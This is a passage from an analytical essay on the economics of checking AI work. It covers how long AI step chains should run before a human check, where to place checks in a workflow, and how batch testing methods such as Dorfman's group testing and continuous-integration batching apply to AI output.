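That last condition can fail too. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ran a model twice on 10,000 sampled steps of a puzzle and found no step that it got wrong both times. But in their full experiment, when they kept long and badly formatted answers, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. One step took 18 rounds to settle. In everyday work, the obvious danger is an ambiguous request, which AI may misread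 the same way on every attempt.

### Perfect checks and free attempts

In the model, a check of the last output reveals every failure. If the check misses some, the person stops repeating the chain too soon. Long chains then seem to take less work than they do, because someone else has to deal with the missed errors.

Demirer and colleagues also assume that AI attempts cost nothing, as under a subscription with no charge per use. But AI work may carry a fee, or the person may have to wait for it. If each AI step takes *a* minutes of the person's time, with any fee converted to minutes, then an attempt takes *F* + (*v* + *a*)*n* minutes. Time spent running a step therefore has the same effect as time spent checking it. The table above would also apply if the check took 20 minutes regardless of the number of steps and the person had to wait two minutes for each step.

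At the other extreme, nearly all of the cost comes from the AI work, and a check requires no human time. Meyerson and colleagues studied this case with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes more than a million moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. Their system calls a small model separately for each move and repeats the call until one answer leads every other by three votes. It solved the puzzle without an error.

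In their analysis, giving each agent *m* steps at a time multiplies the cost by about 1/*q*^(*m*−1), because two answers agree only if they match at every step. At 99% reliability, agents that handle 100 steps each cost 2.7 times as much as agents that handle one, and agents that handle 500 cost about 150 times as much. The cost is therefore lowest when each agent handles one step. The author's formula gives the same result when *F* is zero, because there is no fixed cost to spread over more steps. This kind of voting suits work that produces short answers a program can compare, which a report rarely does.

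### Repetition against repair

The choice of how many steps to run before a check depends most on the assumption that any mistake means repeating the whole run. Under this assumption, a mistake in the nineteenth of twenty steps means redoing the eighteen good ones before it. People seldom work this way if they can see what went wrong.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise AI agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went through the record from the beginning until they found the first bad step, then told the agent how to correct it. The agent redid the work from there. In two trials, participants instead downloaded the file and fixed the error themselves.

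The table below compares these responses with full repetition. The author calculated the figures using the same values as before (*F* = 20, *v* = 2, *q* = 0.95). In the middle column, the person finds the first wrong step, AI continues from there, and the person checks the steps still unverified. In the last column, the person repairs every error during the first check, and each repair takes ten minutes, including any changes to later steps.

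| Steps in the chain | Start again from the beginning | Restart from the first wrong step | Repair each error on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 372 | 8.6 | 2.7 |

(All costs are in minutes per step.)

Repair on the spot removes the penalty on length entirely. A chain of *n* steps contains *np* errors on average, so with a repair time of *r* the cost per step is *F*/*n* + *v* + *rp*, which keeps falling as the chain grows. Restarting from the first wrong step removes most of the penalty. Each step fails *p*/*q* times on average before it succeeds, and each failure leads to one more check of the steps from that point on. The cost per step is

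*F*/*n* + *v* + (*p*/*q*) × (*F* + *v*(*n* + 1)/2).

The part of the cost that grows with *n* now grows linearly instead of exponentially. The best chain length rises from 10 steps to about 20, and going to 30 adds almost no cost. If the check's cost is entirely fixed and AI attempts are free, nothing in the formula grows with *n*, so the longest chain is the cheapest.

These figures leave out the time needed to find the error. With a search like the one Zhou and colleagues observed, that time is limited because each search starts from the last step known to be right, so the person looks at every good step at most once and at every failure once. At a minute per look, this adds no more than 1.05 minutes per step, whatever the length of the chain. But this search works only if the agent keeps intermediate outputs that a person can read. If only the final report remains, the first column applies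 again.

AI can also repair some of its own errors before anyone checks. If it repairs half of them, the rate of remaining errors falls from 5% to 2.5%. The best run length then doubles to about 39 steps, assuming a check takes the same effort at any run length and a failed run is repeated in full. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models long runs and finds that their survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers from it.

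### Checks during a run against checks at its end

If the person can restart from the first wrong step, a check partway through avoids further AI work based on an early mistake. Zhou and colleagues measured this saving with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant supervised every kind of task once with a check only at the end and once with intermediate checks at points chosen by a model.

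Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.5%. Time fell by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

The chains had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step. Each chain would succeed about a third of the time, so all three were close to the length recommended by the formula for a fixed check and full repetition. Shorter chains still did better, partly because the total included the agent's running time, which made up 78% of it, compared with 13% for checks and 9% for locating errors. A person who could do something else while the agent ran would gain less from stopping it early.

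The saving is probably somewhat overstated for another reason. Every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error, but at the assumed success rates about a third of runs would have none, and an intermediate check in those runs would only add time. On the other hand, the study offers rare evidence that longer chains take longer to check. The average check took 38% less time when participants had only the most recent steps to consider, which is hard to explain if the time per check is entirely fixed.

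Two papers from October 2026 compare AI checks made during a run with AI checks made after it. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 designs with seven coding models on two sets of about thirty tasks, one from Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) and one from SWE-bench Verified (fixes to real software). The table gives the range of average results for three groups of designs, relative to agents without added checks.

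| Kind of check | Change on Terminal-Bench | Change on SWE-bench | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to the agent during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 points | −0.3 to +3.6 points | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Agent rechecks its own work at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 points | −0.5 to +6.2 points | Up to 1.76 times |
| Separate AI critic reviews the work at the end | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

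Review by a critic at the end did best, but this may be because the critic was a different model with a fresh view of the work, while the reminders asked the agent to check itself. No design used a separate critic during the run, so the results do not show that the end is the best time to check.

Zhang and colleagues ran two designs both at the end and somewhat earlier, to leave time for repairs, which allows a cleaner comparison of timing. Asking the agent to recheck its work raised accuracy on SWE-bench by 4.1 points when done early and lowered it by 0.3 when done at the end. Telling the agent that its work was not yet acceptable raised accuracy by 6.2 points early and 4.1 at the end. Both designs also did better on Terminal-Bench when run early. With so few tasks, gaps of a point or two mean little, but all four comparisons favor the earlier timing. In one run, the critic found a real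 fault, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it could finish the repair.

Using the critic was also inexpensive compared with repeating the work. After the review, the agent repaired its existing work, and the whole process cost on average at most a quarter more than a single run. Starting again even once would have roughly doubled the cost.

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) studied a stronger check during the run. Before a coding agent acts, it proposes several possible actions and a verifier picks one. The researchers applied this check to every step or to a few selected steps, and compared it with letting the agent finish three runs and choosing among the results. The table shows the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agent solved with each of two models, and the cost relative to no checks.

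| When the check happens | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| After three complete runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| At every step, by the same model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| At about 3.5% of steps, by a small trained model | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

Checking every step more than tripled the cost and hardly changed the results. It shortened the runs, from 46 steps to 39 with MiniMax-M2.7, but generating and comparing the extra actions cost far more than this saved. The costs in the last row leave out the small verifier, which Zou and colleagues treat as free because it runs locally. More frequent checks could also do harm. On a harder subset of 202 tasks, runs with one version of the trained verifier solved 72.3% when it checked about one step in 200, but 67.2% when it checked every step, slightly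 below the 68.5% solved without any checks.

In a preliminary experiment, checking every fifth step solved 75.0% of tasks at 1.39 times the basic cost. Checking only in the closing phase of the run, which covered about 4% of steps, solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the basic cost. Each setting was run only once, and the success rate without checks varied by about 1.4 points between runs, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Still, the regular checks covered about five times as many steps and showed no sign of a benefit.

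## Where in a workflow to place the checks

When all the steps in a workflow are equally reliable, only the number of steps between checks matters. Most workflows mix steps that AI does well with steps it does badly, so the position of each check matters too. Choosing a person or AI for each step separately, based on which needs less human time, and then checking everything AI does can more than double the time a job takes, as a three-step example from Demirer and colleagues shows.

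The table gives their figures, read here as minutes. The last column is the time for one check divided by AI's chance of success.

| Step | By hand | One check | AI's chance of success | AI with its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and the person checks only the output of the third, each attempt takes 4 minutes of checking and succeeds about 26% of the time, so the expected time is 15.6 minutes. AI now does the second step, even though a person could do it by hand in about half the time AI would need if that step were checked separately.

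### Two reasons to hand over a step that people do faster

The second step is worth including in the chain only because it connects the first step to the quick check at the end. The third step alone takes 4.4 minutes. Adding the second raises this to 14.8, an increase of 10.4 minutes for a step that takes only 6 by hand. But the first step can then join the chain too, which adds 0.8 minutes and saves 25.

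A step can also be worth adding without such a connection. If AI succeeded at the second step half the time, doing the step with its own check would take 7 minutes, so a person would still be faster by hand. But adding it to the third step's chain would add only 4.4 minutes. The chain skips the second step's own check, so the added time depends on how often the step makes the whole chain fail. In this example, the second step is worth adding to the chain once AI succeeds at it more than about 43% of the time, although a person remains faster at the step by itself until AI reaches about 58%.

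Demirer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. However large a person's advantage at a step, there is some range of costs and success rates for the two neighboring steps where it is cheapest for AI to do that step along with some or all of the work around it. They also prove that raising AI's success rate at any of the three steps never returns the middle step to the person. Both results assume that the rest of the workflow is fixed and that no chain extends beyond the three steps, so a longer workflow may have a cheaper arrangement that the three-step comparison misses.

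The example also depends heavily on the check being perfect, because nearly three quarters of the chain's attempts fail. Suppose the check misses one bad output in ten and the person makes no mistakes in work done by hand. By the author's own calculation, about 22% of the outputs the person accepts from the chain are then wrong, compared with about 1% when AI does only the third step. The chain still saves 23 minutes, but it is worthwhile only if each missed error wastes less than about 110 minutes.

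### Searching every arrangement

Three steps allow 13 arrangements, and twenty steps allow about 166 million. Demirer and colleagues avoid comparing them all by using dynamic programming, which solves short stretches of the workflow first and reuses the answers.

Let *C*[*k*] be the lowest expected cost of the first *k* steps, with *C*[0] = 0. Let *h*ₖ be the time that step *k* takes by hand and *F*ₖ the time for one check of its output. Either the person does step *k* by hand, or a chain ends there. If the chain starts just after step *j*, the total is

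*C*[*j*] + *F*ₖ/(*q*ⱼ₊₁ × … × *q*ₖ).

*C*[*k*] is the smallest of these totals over all possible starting points, or *C*[*k* − 1] + *h*ₖ if doing the step by hand costs less.

In the three-step example, *C*[1] is 25 minutes, because the person does the first step by hand. *C*[2] is 12.3, from a chain of the first two steps with a check after the second. For the third step, there are four candidates:

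- doing it by hand after that chain, for 20.3 minutes
- giving it to AI with a separate check, for 16.7
- doing the first step by hand and chaining the other two, for 39.8
- chaining all three, for 15.6

A workflow of twenty steps requires only 230 such comparisons, which a spreadsheet can handle. If each step adds *v* minutes to the check, the method still works, but the user must add *v* times the number of steps in the chain to *F*ₖ (this extension is the author's own).

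The second-best arrangement takes 16.7 minutes and adds a check after the unreliable second step. It becomes the best arrangement if AI's success rate at that step falls below about 22%. With the extra check, a failure at the third step doesn't force AI to repeat the second, which would take several attempts to get right again. Below about 12%, doing the second step by hand is better.

In a chain, a person checks only the last step's output, so it helps to end the chain where the output is quick to check. If checking the third step took 12 minutes instead of 4, chaining all three steps would take 47 minutes. The best plan would be to stop the chain after the second step and do the third by hand, which would take 20.3 minutes in total. But a quick check at the end helps only if it exposes earlier mistakes. For example, a person can read a slide with three headline figures in a minute without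 learning whether AI pulled the right data.

### The order of the steps

Two workflows can contain the same steps and gain different amounts from AI. Demirer and colleagues show this with two hard steps and two easier ones. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds at it 30% of the time. An easier step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. Neither kind is worth giving to AI by itself, because the expected checking time is longer than doing the step by hand: 11.7 minutes for a hard step and 8.6 for an easier one.

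If easier and hard steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps come first and the hard ones last, AI can do both easier steps under one check. Those two steps then take 12.2 minutes instead of 16 by hand, and the whole job takes about 24.2 minutes.

The order of steps is fixed in the model. It is often fixed in practice too, since a report, for example, cannot be written before its data are collected. Where the order can be changed, the example suggests putting the steps that AI does well next to one another.

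Demirer and colleagues measure how scattered these steps are with a fragmentation index. The index is the average time the work would take someone who could foresee which steps AI would get right at the first attempt. This person would run each unbroken stretch of such steps as a chain with one check, or do the stretch by hand if that were quicker. They would handle every other step separately, by hand or with repeated AI attempts, whichever took less time. All times are in units of one check, which is assumed to take equally long at every step.

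If every step takes at least as long by hand as one check, the index equals

Σ(1 − *q*ᵢ) × min(*h*ᵢ, 1/*q*ᵢ) + Σ*q*ᵢ − Σ*q*ᵢ₋₁*q*ᵢ.

The first sum is the expected cost of the steps that AI gets wrong at the first attempt. The rest of the formula is the expected number of chains. A chain begins wherever AI gets a step right after getting the previous one wrong, which happens with probability *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ₋₁). Only the final sum depends on the order of the steps. It is largest, and the index is therefore lowest, when reliable steps are next to each other.

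Suppose a workflow has four steps, each of which takes twice as long to do by hand as to check. AI succeeds 90% of the time at two of them and 20% of the time at the other two (these figures are the author's own). The index is 4.6 if the reliable steps come first and 5.1 if the two kinds alternate. The shortest average time a person without foresight could achieve, measured in checks, is 5.2 for the first order and 6.2 for the second. In this example, the index ranks the two orders correctly but shows only half the difference between them.

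Demirer and colleagues prove that the index is between a quarter and 5/4 of the lowest achievable cost, so an index of 10 could go with a true cost of anywhere from 8 to 40 checks. The lower bound drops to an eighth if some steps take less time by hand than a check. In practice the range may be narrower, since the highest true cost they found was about 1.5 times the index, or 2.3 times when some steps were very quick by hand.

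The simple greedy rule described earlier for building chains comes from the same proof, which sets the cut-off at a 50% chance of success. If AI succeeds at a step less than half the time, the rule keeps that step separate from the others, and the person gives it to AI only if that takes less time than doing it by hand.

For steps with a 95% success rate and equal checks, the rule places a check after every 13 steps, which takes about 7% longer than the best spacing of 19 or 20. In the three-step example, it places a check after each step, for a total of about 37 minutes instead of 15.6, because it doesn't adjust for the first step's check taking six times as long as the third's. The rule is adequate when checks take similar amounts of time, but otherwise searching all the arrangements is safer.

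### Why better AI may bring little gain at first

The best places for checks change as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a hard step followed by an easy one. These take the same times as the second and third steps of the first example. AI's overall quality, α, runs from 0 to 1. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α^11, so its success rate at the hard step stays low until α is close to 1.

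When AI quality is below 0.5, doing both steps by hand is cheapest. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the person does the hard step and AI does the easy one. Above that, AI does both steps, and one check covers them both. The table applies the paper's formulas to six levels of quality.

| AI quality | Success at the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Almost 0% | Both by hand | 14.0 |
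| 0.60 | 0.4% | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | 9% | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | One chain | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | 100% | One chain | 4.0 |

Raising quality from 0.80 to 0.90 saves about half a minute, while raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 saves more than six minutes. An improvement of 0.01 saves about three seconds just below the second switch and about 80 seconds just above it, because above it AI does two steps and the more difficult one responds strongly to better quality.

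Demirer and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. While the arrangement stays the same, each further improvement in α saves less than the one before. When the best arrangement changes, the saving from a further improvement never drops and almost always jumps. They compare this with the productivity J-curve, where technologies such as electricity brought modest gains until firms reorganized production around them. The model explains a slow start followed by faster gains, but not an initial loss, because better AI never raises the lowest achievable cost.

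The larger gains also depend on moving the checks. At a quality of 0.95, the job would take 10.2 minutes if a person still did the hard step by hand, and 7.4 minutes if the AI did it as part of a chain. With perfect AI, the times would be 10 and 4 minutes. A team that left its checks where they were could therefore conclude that a better model had hardly helped, when the problem was where it had placed the checks.

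### Evidence from how people use AI

If shared checks influence where people use AI, the steps that AI does should come in unbroken runs. Demirer and colleagues test this with two collections of workflows.

The first uses O*NET, a US government database that lists 17,925 tasks across 872 occupations. Human raters in an earlier study had judged whether a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. Demirer and colleagues count the 44% of tasks that met this standard as exposed to AI. They measure actual AI use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks. By this measure, 13% of tasks are done with AI. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence.

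The second collection is the Process Classification Framework of APQC, a productivity research organization. Its members list the steps of business processes such as procurement in the order people perform them. The sample has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. These steps have no AI labels, so Demirer and colleagues matched each step to the O*NET task with the most similar wording and copied its labels. They found a close enough match for only 15% of the steps and treated the rest as neither exposed to AI nor done with it, which leaves 12% of steps exposed and 4% done with AI.

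| Prediction | O*NET occupations | APQC processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps form runs (average length) | 1.45 steps, longer than chance | 1.16 steps, against 1.09 by chance |
| AI use is likelier beside an AI step | 11 points likelier, or 4 to 6 with controls | Too few comparable steps |
| Scattered exposed steps mean less AI use (change per standard deviation) | −0.01 to −0.09, indistinguishable from zero | −0.26 to −0.35, significant |

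The comparison with chance for the first prediction comes from shuffling the steps within each workflow 1,000 times. The observed runs were longer than nearly all of the shuffled ones in both collections, but they were still short. The average run in O*NET was 1.45 steps, so at least 55% of the runs there contained a single step, which requires no chain.

The second prediction is closest to the three-step example. Testing it requires comparing the same step in different surroundings, so Demirer and colleagues use O*NET's groups of similar tasks from different occupations. One group, analyzing operational or research data, includes tasks done by astronomers and by receptionists. Across 10,708 tasks, people were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or after. The gap shrank to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within families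 of occupations or within groups of similar tasks. In those comparisons, AI use two positions away made almost no difference.

Differences in AI use between occupations could create such a gap without any chains, but they cannot fully explain it. The link between adjacent tasks was stronger in their actual order than when the same occupations' tasks were shuffled. The gap also remained, at 6 to 9 points with controls, when Demirer and colleagues kept only the most similar tasks in each group, which excluded receptionists, for example.

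The third prediction is that, among workflows with the same share of exposed steps (those AI can do), the ones where these steps are more scattered use less AI. To measure scatter, Demirer and colleagues count each unbroken run of exposed steps as one unit and each remaining step as another, then divide by the number of steps. A workflow of five steps scores 1 if AI can do none of them and 0.8 if AI can do two neighboring ones. More scattered workflows used less AI in the APQC data, but there was no detectable relationship in O*NET. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the measure working better where people recorded the order of steps, as in the APQC data, than where a language model inferred it.

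That is plausible, but copying the labels could also have produced the APQC result. Neighboring steps in a process often have similar names and may match the same O*NET task. They would then share its labels, so exposure and AI use would appear in the same runs. Shuffling the steps would not reveal this problem. Shared labels could also have lengthened the runs in the first test. The size of the third result also depends on the matching. When Demirer and colleagues varied how close a match had to be, the estimate stayed negative but ranged from −0.11 to −0.63.

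They also tested how well the language model orders steps. Given 345 short, shuffled APQC sequences, the model put 70% of neighboring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and reproduced 24% of the sequences exactly. On records of 215,715 real cases, including loan applications and hospital care for sepsis, it ordered 79% of all pairs correctly. The model can evidently predict some of the order of work. However, the predictions depend on which steps are neighbors, and ordering a pair correctly does not ensure that the model places the two steps side by side. It could get the general order right and still group tasks by topic, which would lengthen the runs if people use AI for certain topics.

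The O*NET results were similar with ten other prompts for ordering the tasks. They became less certain when Demirer and colleagues kept only tasks that workers perform frequently, because rare tasks might interrupt real runs. The runs were longer than the shuffled average in eleven of the twelve versions of this test, but clearly longer in only four.

None of these tests measures whether a check took place or what it cost. A conversation with Claude about a task does not show whether anyone verified the result, and Demirer and colleagues do not separate checked steps from unchecked ones. They describe their findings as associations, not causal effects. The results are consistent with people using one check for several neighboring steps, but AI use could cluster for other reasons.

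### Learning as another reason for clusters

One such reason, which Trammell (2026) proposes in *Workflows and Automation*, is that doing a task can make a worker better at related tasks. If AI can do only the first few tasks in a related group, workers may keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest, so output hardly rises. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more, because workers no longer need the practice. The gain is larger still if machines also learn by doing and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person.

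This explanation does not depend on verification, so AI use could cluster even if checks cost nothing. A firm in this position would gain little from moving its checkpoints until AI could take over most of the related work.

Shared checks would make AI use more likely in neighboring steps, even ones that draw on different skills, while learning would make it more likely in related steps, even ones far apart in the workflow. The weak link between steps two positions apart fits shared checks somewhat better, but the O*NET data cannot show which explanation is right, because the language model may have placed related tasks next to each other.

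## Checking separate pieces of work together

Since the checker of a set of separate items can accept nine pieces and send back the tenth, the penalty that limits the length of a chain disappears. Suppose AI redoes the rejected pieces and they join the next sitting. A sitting of *n* pieces costs *F* + *vn* and yields *qn* good pieces on average, so the cost per accepted piece (the author's own formula) is

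(*F*/*n* + *v*)/*q*.

With *F* = 20 minutes, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.95, a set of twenty takes 3.2 minutes per accepted piece, compared with 8.4 minutes per step for a chain of twenty steps that starts again after every failure. The formula puts no limit on the size of a set, so any limit has to come from the wait for the check or from the reviewer's attention. Rejected pieces should also wait for the next sitting, because checking each of them separately, at 22 minutes a time, would raise the average for sets of twenty from 3.2 minutes to 4.2.

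A checker can read every piece in one sitting, run a single test on the whole set, or read only a sample. Reading everything is always possible, but it saves much time only if the pieces share a context. A single test works only where one exists, and most written work has none. Sampling suits work where some missed errors are tolerable, or where errors tend to affect many pieces at once.

### One sitting with a shared context

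Ten changes to one program share one context, while ten unrelated memos need ten. With the earlier values of 5 minutes to start a sitting (*s*), 15 to load a context (*g*) and 2 per piece, that is the difference between 40 minutes and 175. Most sets fall somewhere in between. If a set draws on *c* different contexts, checking it costs

*s* + *gc* + *vn*.

Ten pieces from three projects take 70 minutes to check if the reviewer finishes one project before opening the next. If four pieces come from one project and three from each of the others, a reviewer who takes them in random order loads a project's context 7.6 times on average. Assuming each return to a project requires a full reload, the review then takes about 139 minutes, so sorting the pieces by project first saves about half the time.

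Whether pieces are worth checking together depends on the material they share, not the type of document. A reviewer who has just read a contract can judge ten memos on it. Two changes to distant parts of a large program may share little material, unlike the questions in the experiment by Dücker and colleagues, which were about the same files. A practical test is whether the reviewer would check the next piece against a document that is already open. If so, the piece adds about *v* to the verification cost, and otherwise *g* + *v*.

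### One test for a whole set

Reading the pieces in one sitting still costs *v* for each one. A test that covers all the pieces at once can avoid most of that cost. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) works out how much such a test saves. The US Public Health Service and the Selective Service System were testing every man called up for the army for syphilis, using a separate laboratory analysis of each man's blood. Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and analysing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, and if the result is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately.

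Let *k* be the size of a group and *p* the chance that one member is faulty, independently of the others. A group passes with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and then it needs one test. Otherwise it needs 1 + *k* tests. The expected number per group is 1 + *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*), and dividing by *k* gives the tests per item:

1/*k* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The 1/*k* is each item's share of the group test, and the rest is the chance that the item is in a group that fails. The table gives Dorfman's best group sizes and the average number of tests per item for each. The last column gives the lowest average that any procedure could achieve with perfect tests, using a bound from information theory in Aldridge and Ellis (2021), *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*.

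| Error rate | Best group size | Tests per item | Lower bound for any procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 8 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Aldridge and Ellis note that for a small error rate *p*, the best group size is close to 1/√*p* and the number of tests per item is close to 2√*p*. Halving the number of tests therefore requires an error rate four times lower. The best groups are much smaller than the best chains because a failed group of *k* items needs *k* more checks, while a failed chain needs only one more. At an error rate of 1%, a group should have 11 members, while a chain with a fixed check should run for about 100 steps.

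Grouping saves tests only if (1 − *p*)^*k* is greater than 1/*k*. Groups of three meet this condition at higher error rates than any other group size, up to 1 − (1/3)^(1/3), or about 31%. More elaborate procedures can save tests at slightly higher rates, but Aldridge and Ellis cite a proof that testing every item separately is best once the error rate reaches 38.2%.

Choosing the group size requires a reasonable estimate of *p*. Dorfman reports that syphilis rates among white men ranged from about 0.5% in Wisconsin to 5% in Arizona. The best group sizes for those rates are about 15 and 5. In Arizona, groups of 15 would have taken 0.60 tests per man, compared with 0.43 for groups of 5.

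Dorfman says the method requires that faults be rare and that a group be easier to observe than its members are separately. Most AI-written text fails the second condition. Someone who wants to know whether any of ten letters contains a mistake has to read all ten, because letters can't be combined into one sample. The condition holds when a program or a sum can check all the pieces at once. A bookkeeper can compare the total of fifty AI-entered expenses with the bank statement, and a programmer can run one test suite on ten changes.

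### Software changes tested together

Software firms use group tests daily in continuous integration, where a server automatically builds and tests each change that programmers submit to a shared code base. When the tests are slow or the machines expensive, the server merges several changes and tests them as one batch. If the batch fails, the server can test every change separately, as Dorfman did, or use bisection, which splits the batch in half, tests both halves and keeps splitting those that fail. Bisection takes 2 log₂(*k*) + 1 runs to isolate one faulty change among *k*, including the first run on the whole batch.

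In a batch of eight changes with one fault, bisection needs seven runs and Dorfman's method needs nine. With two faults, bisection can need nine runs, one more than testing each change separately. In a failing batch of four, bisection needs at least five runs and Dorfman's method needs exactly five. *Software Batch Testing to Reduce Build Test Executions* (Beheshtian, 2020) therefore recommends bisecting large batches only until four changes remain.

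Beheshtian simulated several methods on the test records of nine open-source projects. On average, testing in batches of four, then testing each item separately if the batch failed, saved 48% of the runs, and bisection that stopped at four saved 50%. The table compares the savings from batches of four with the savings the author calculated by applying Dorfman's formula to each project's failure rate.

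| Project | Builds that failed | Saving by the formula | Saving in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppet | 7.0% | 50% | 55% |
| metasploit | 7.9% | 47% | 51% |
| gradle | 9.0% | 44% | 49% |
| vagrant | 9.6% | 42% | 56% |
| opal | 9.9% | 41% | 49% |
| graylog2 | 10.5% | 39% | 52% |
| owncloud | 16.1% | 24% | 53% |
| rspec | 19.4% | 17% | 30% |
| ruby | 22.2% | 12% | 33% |

The simulated saving is higher than the formula predicts in every project, probably because failed builds (submitted versions of the software) come in runs and so fall into fewer batches than independent failures would. The clearest example is the owncloud project, where Beheshtian found stretches of consecutive failures followed by stretches of consecutive passes. The formula predicts that 49% of its batches would pass, but the saving implies that 78% did. The maximum, with failures bunched as tightly as possible,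 was 84%.

The saving also depends on how much the changes have in common. Beheshtian combined only builds that required the same environment, since builds that need different database programs cannot share a run. Fallahzadeh, Bavand and Rigby (2023), in *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing*, point out that a batch has to run every test that any of its changes requires. They give an example of eight changes that would need 24 test runs separately but only six as a batch, because many of the tests are the same. One test fails, and finding the fault takes six more runs because the server repeats only that test, which brings the total to 12. The batch would have saved nothing if each change had needed its own tests.

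Unreliable tests can cancel most of the gain from batching. In *Bisecting Commits and Modeling Commit Risk during Testing*, Najafi, Rigby and Shang (2019) used nine months of records from three projects at Ericsson, a maker of telephone networks, to simulate testing changes in batches of up to 20. They then added flaky tests, which can either pass or fail on the same code. A flaky failure in a batch sets off a search for a fault that doesn't exist, while a flaky failure in a change tested alone affects only that change.

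| Ericsson project | Faulty changes | Largest saving without flaky tests | Largest saving with flaky tests | Batch size for that saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8% | 50% | 7% | 2 |
| B | 8.6% | 47% | 14% | 4 |
| C | 2.8% | 74% | 41% | 4 |

The simulated loss is probably too large. Najafi and colleagues counted a full bisection for every flaky failure, although a flaky test may well pass at the first split and end the search. Rerunning a failed batch once before splitting it would also clear any flaky failure that doesn't recur.

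A server can save more tests if changes are grouped by risk. Suppose half of all changes fail 1% of the time and the other half 10% (the author's own example). If they are mixed at random, Dorfman's procedure needs at least 0.45 tests per change on average. If the two kinds are tested separately, each in batches of the best size for it, the average falls to 0.39. Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026), in *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, tried this with changes to the Firefox browser, about 1% of which make it slower. A language model scored each change for risk, and risky changes went into earlier and smaller batches. In simulation, the best version used 32.4% fewer test runs than a baseline modelled on Mozilla's practice, which already uses batches. The longest time to find a faulty change fell by 26.2%.

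That is a large gain for a weak predictor. Given one faulty and one clean change, the best model in the paper ranked the faulty one higher 69% of the time, and its test data contained only 15 faulty changes. In Beheshtian's simulations, batching by risk saved slightly less on average than plain bisection that stopped at batches of four, although it saved more in the ruby project, where the predictions were most accurate.

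All four studies are simulations on past records. Peter Rigby of Concordia University co-wrote or supervised every one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. Three use records from 2021 or earlier, when people wrote nearly all code. Adjusting the formula for a different AI error rate is easy, but AI's failures may not cluster the way failures in human-written code do.

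### What a group test misses

Dorfman's formula assumes that a group fails exactly when at least one of its members would fail alone. The simulations make the same assumption, as Fallahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. They combined past results without running any merged code, so their simulated savings can't reflect three kinds of problems.

Errors can hide one another. If AI enters one expense £100 too high and another £100 too low, the total still matches the bank statement. Dorfman considers a related test, in which a laboratory measures the average impurity of several mixed chemicals. If a mixture of *n* chemicals has less than 1/*n* of the permitted impurity, none of them can exceed the limit. This guarantee depends on impurity never being negative, so it doesn't extend to bookkeeping errors, which can cancel out. In software, a change that stops the program from starting can hide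 every other fault in the batch until someone removes that change. In Ericsson's project B, a quarter of the faulty batches contained two or more faulty changes, so finding one fault doesn't show that the other changes are sound.

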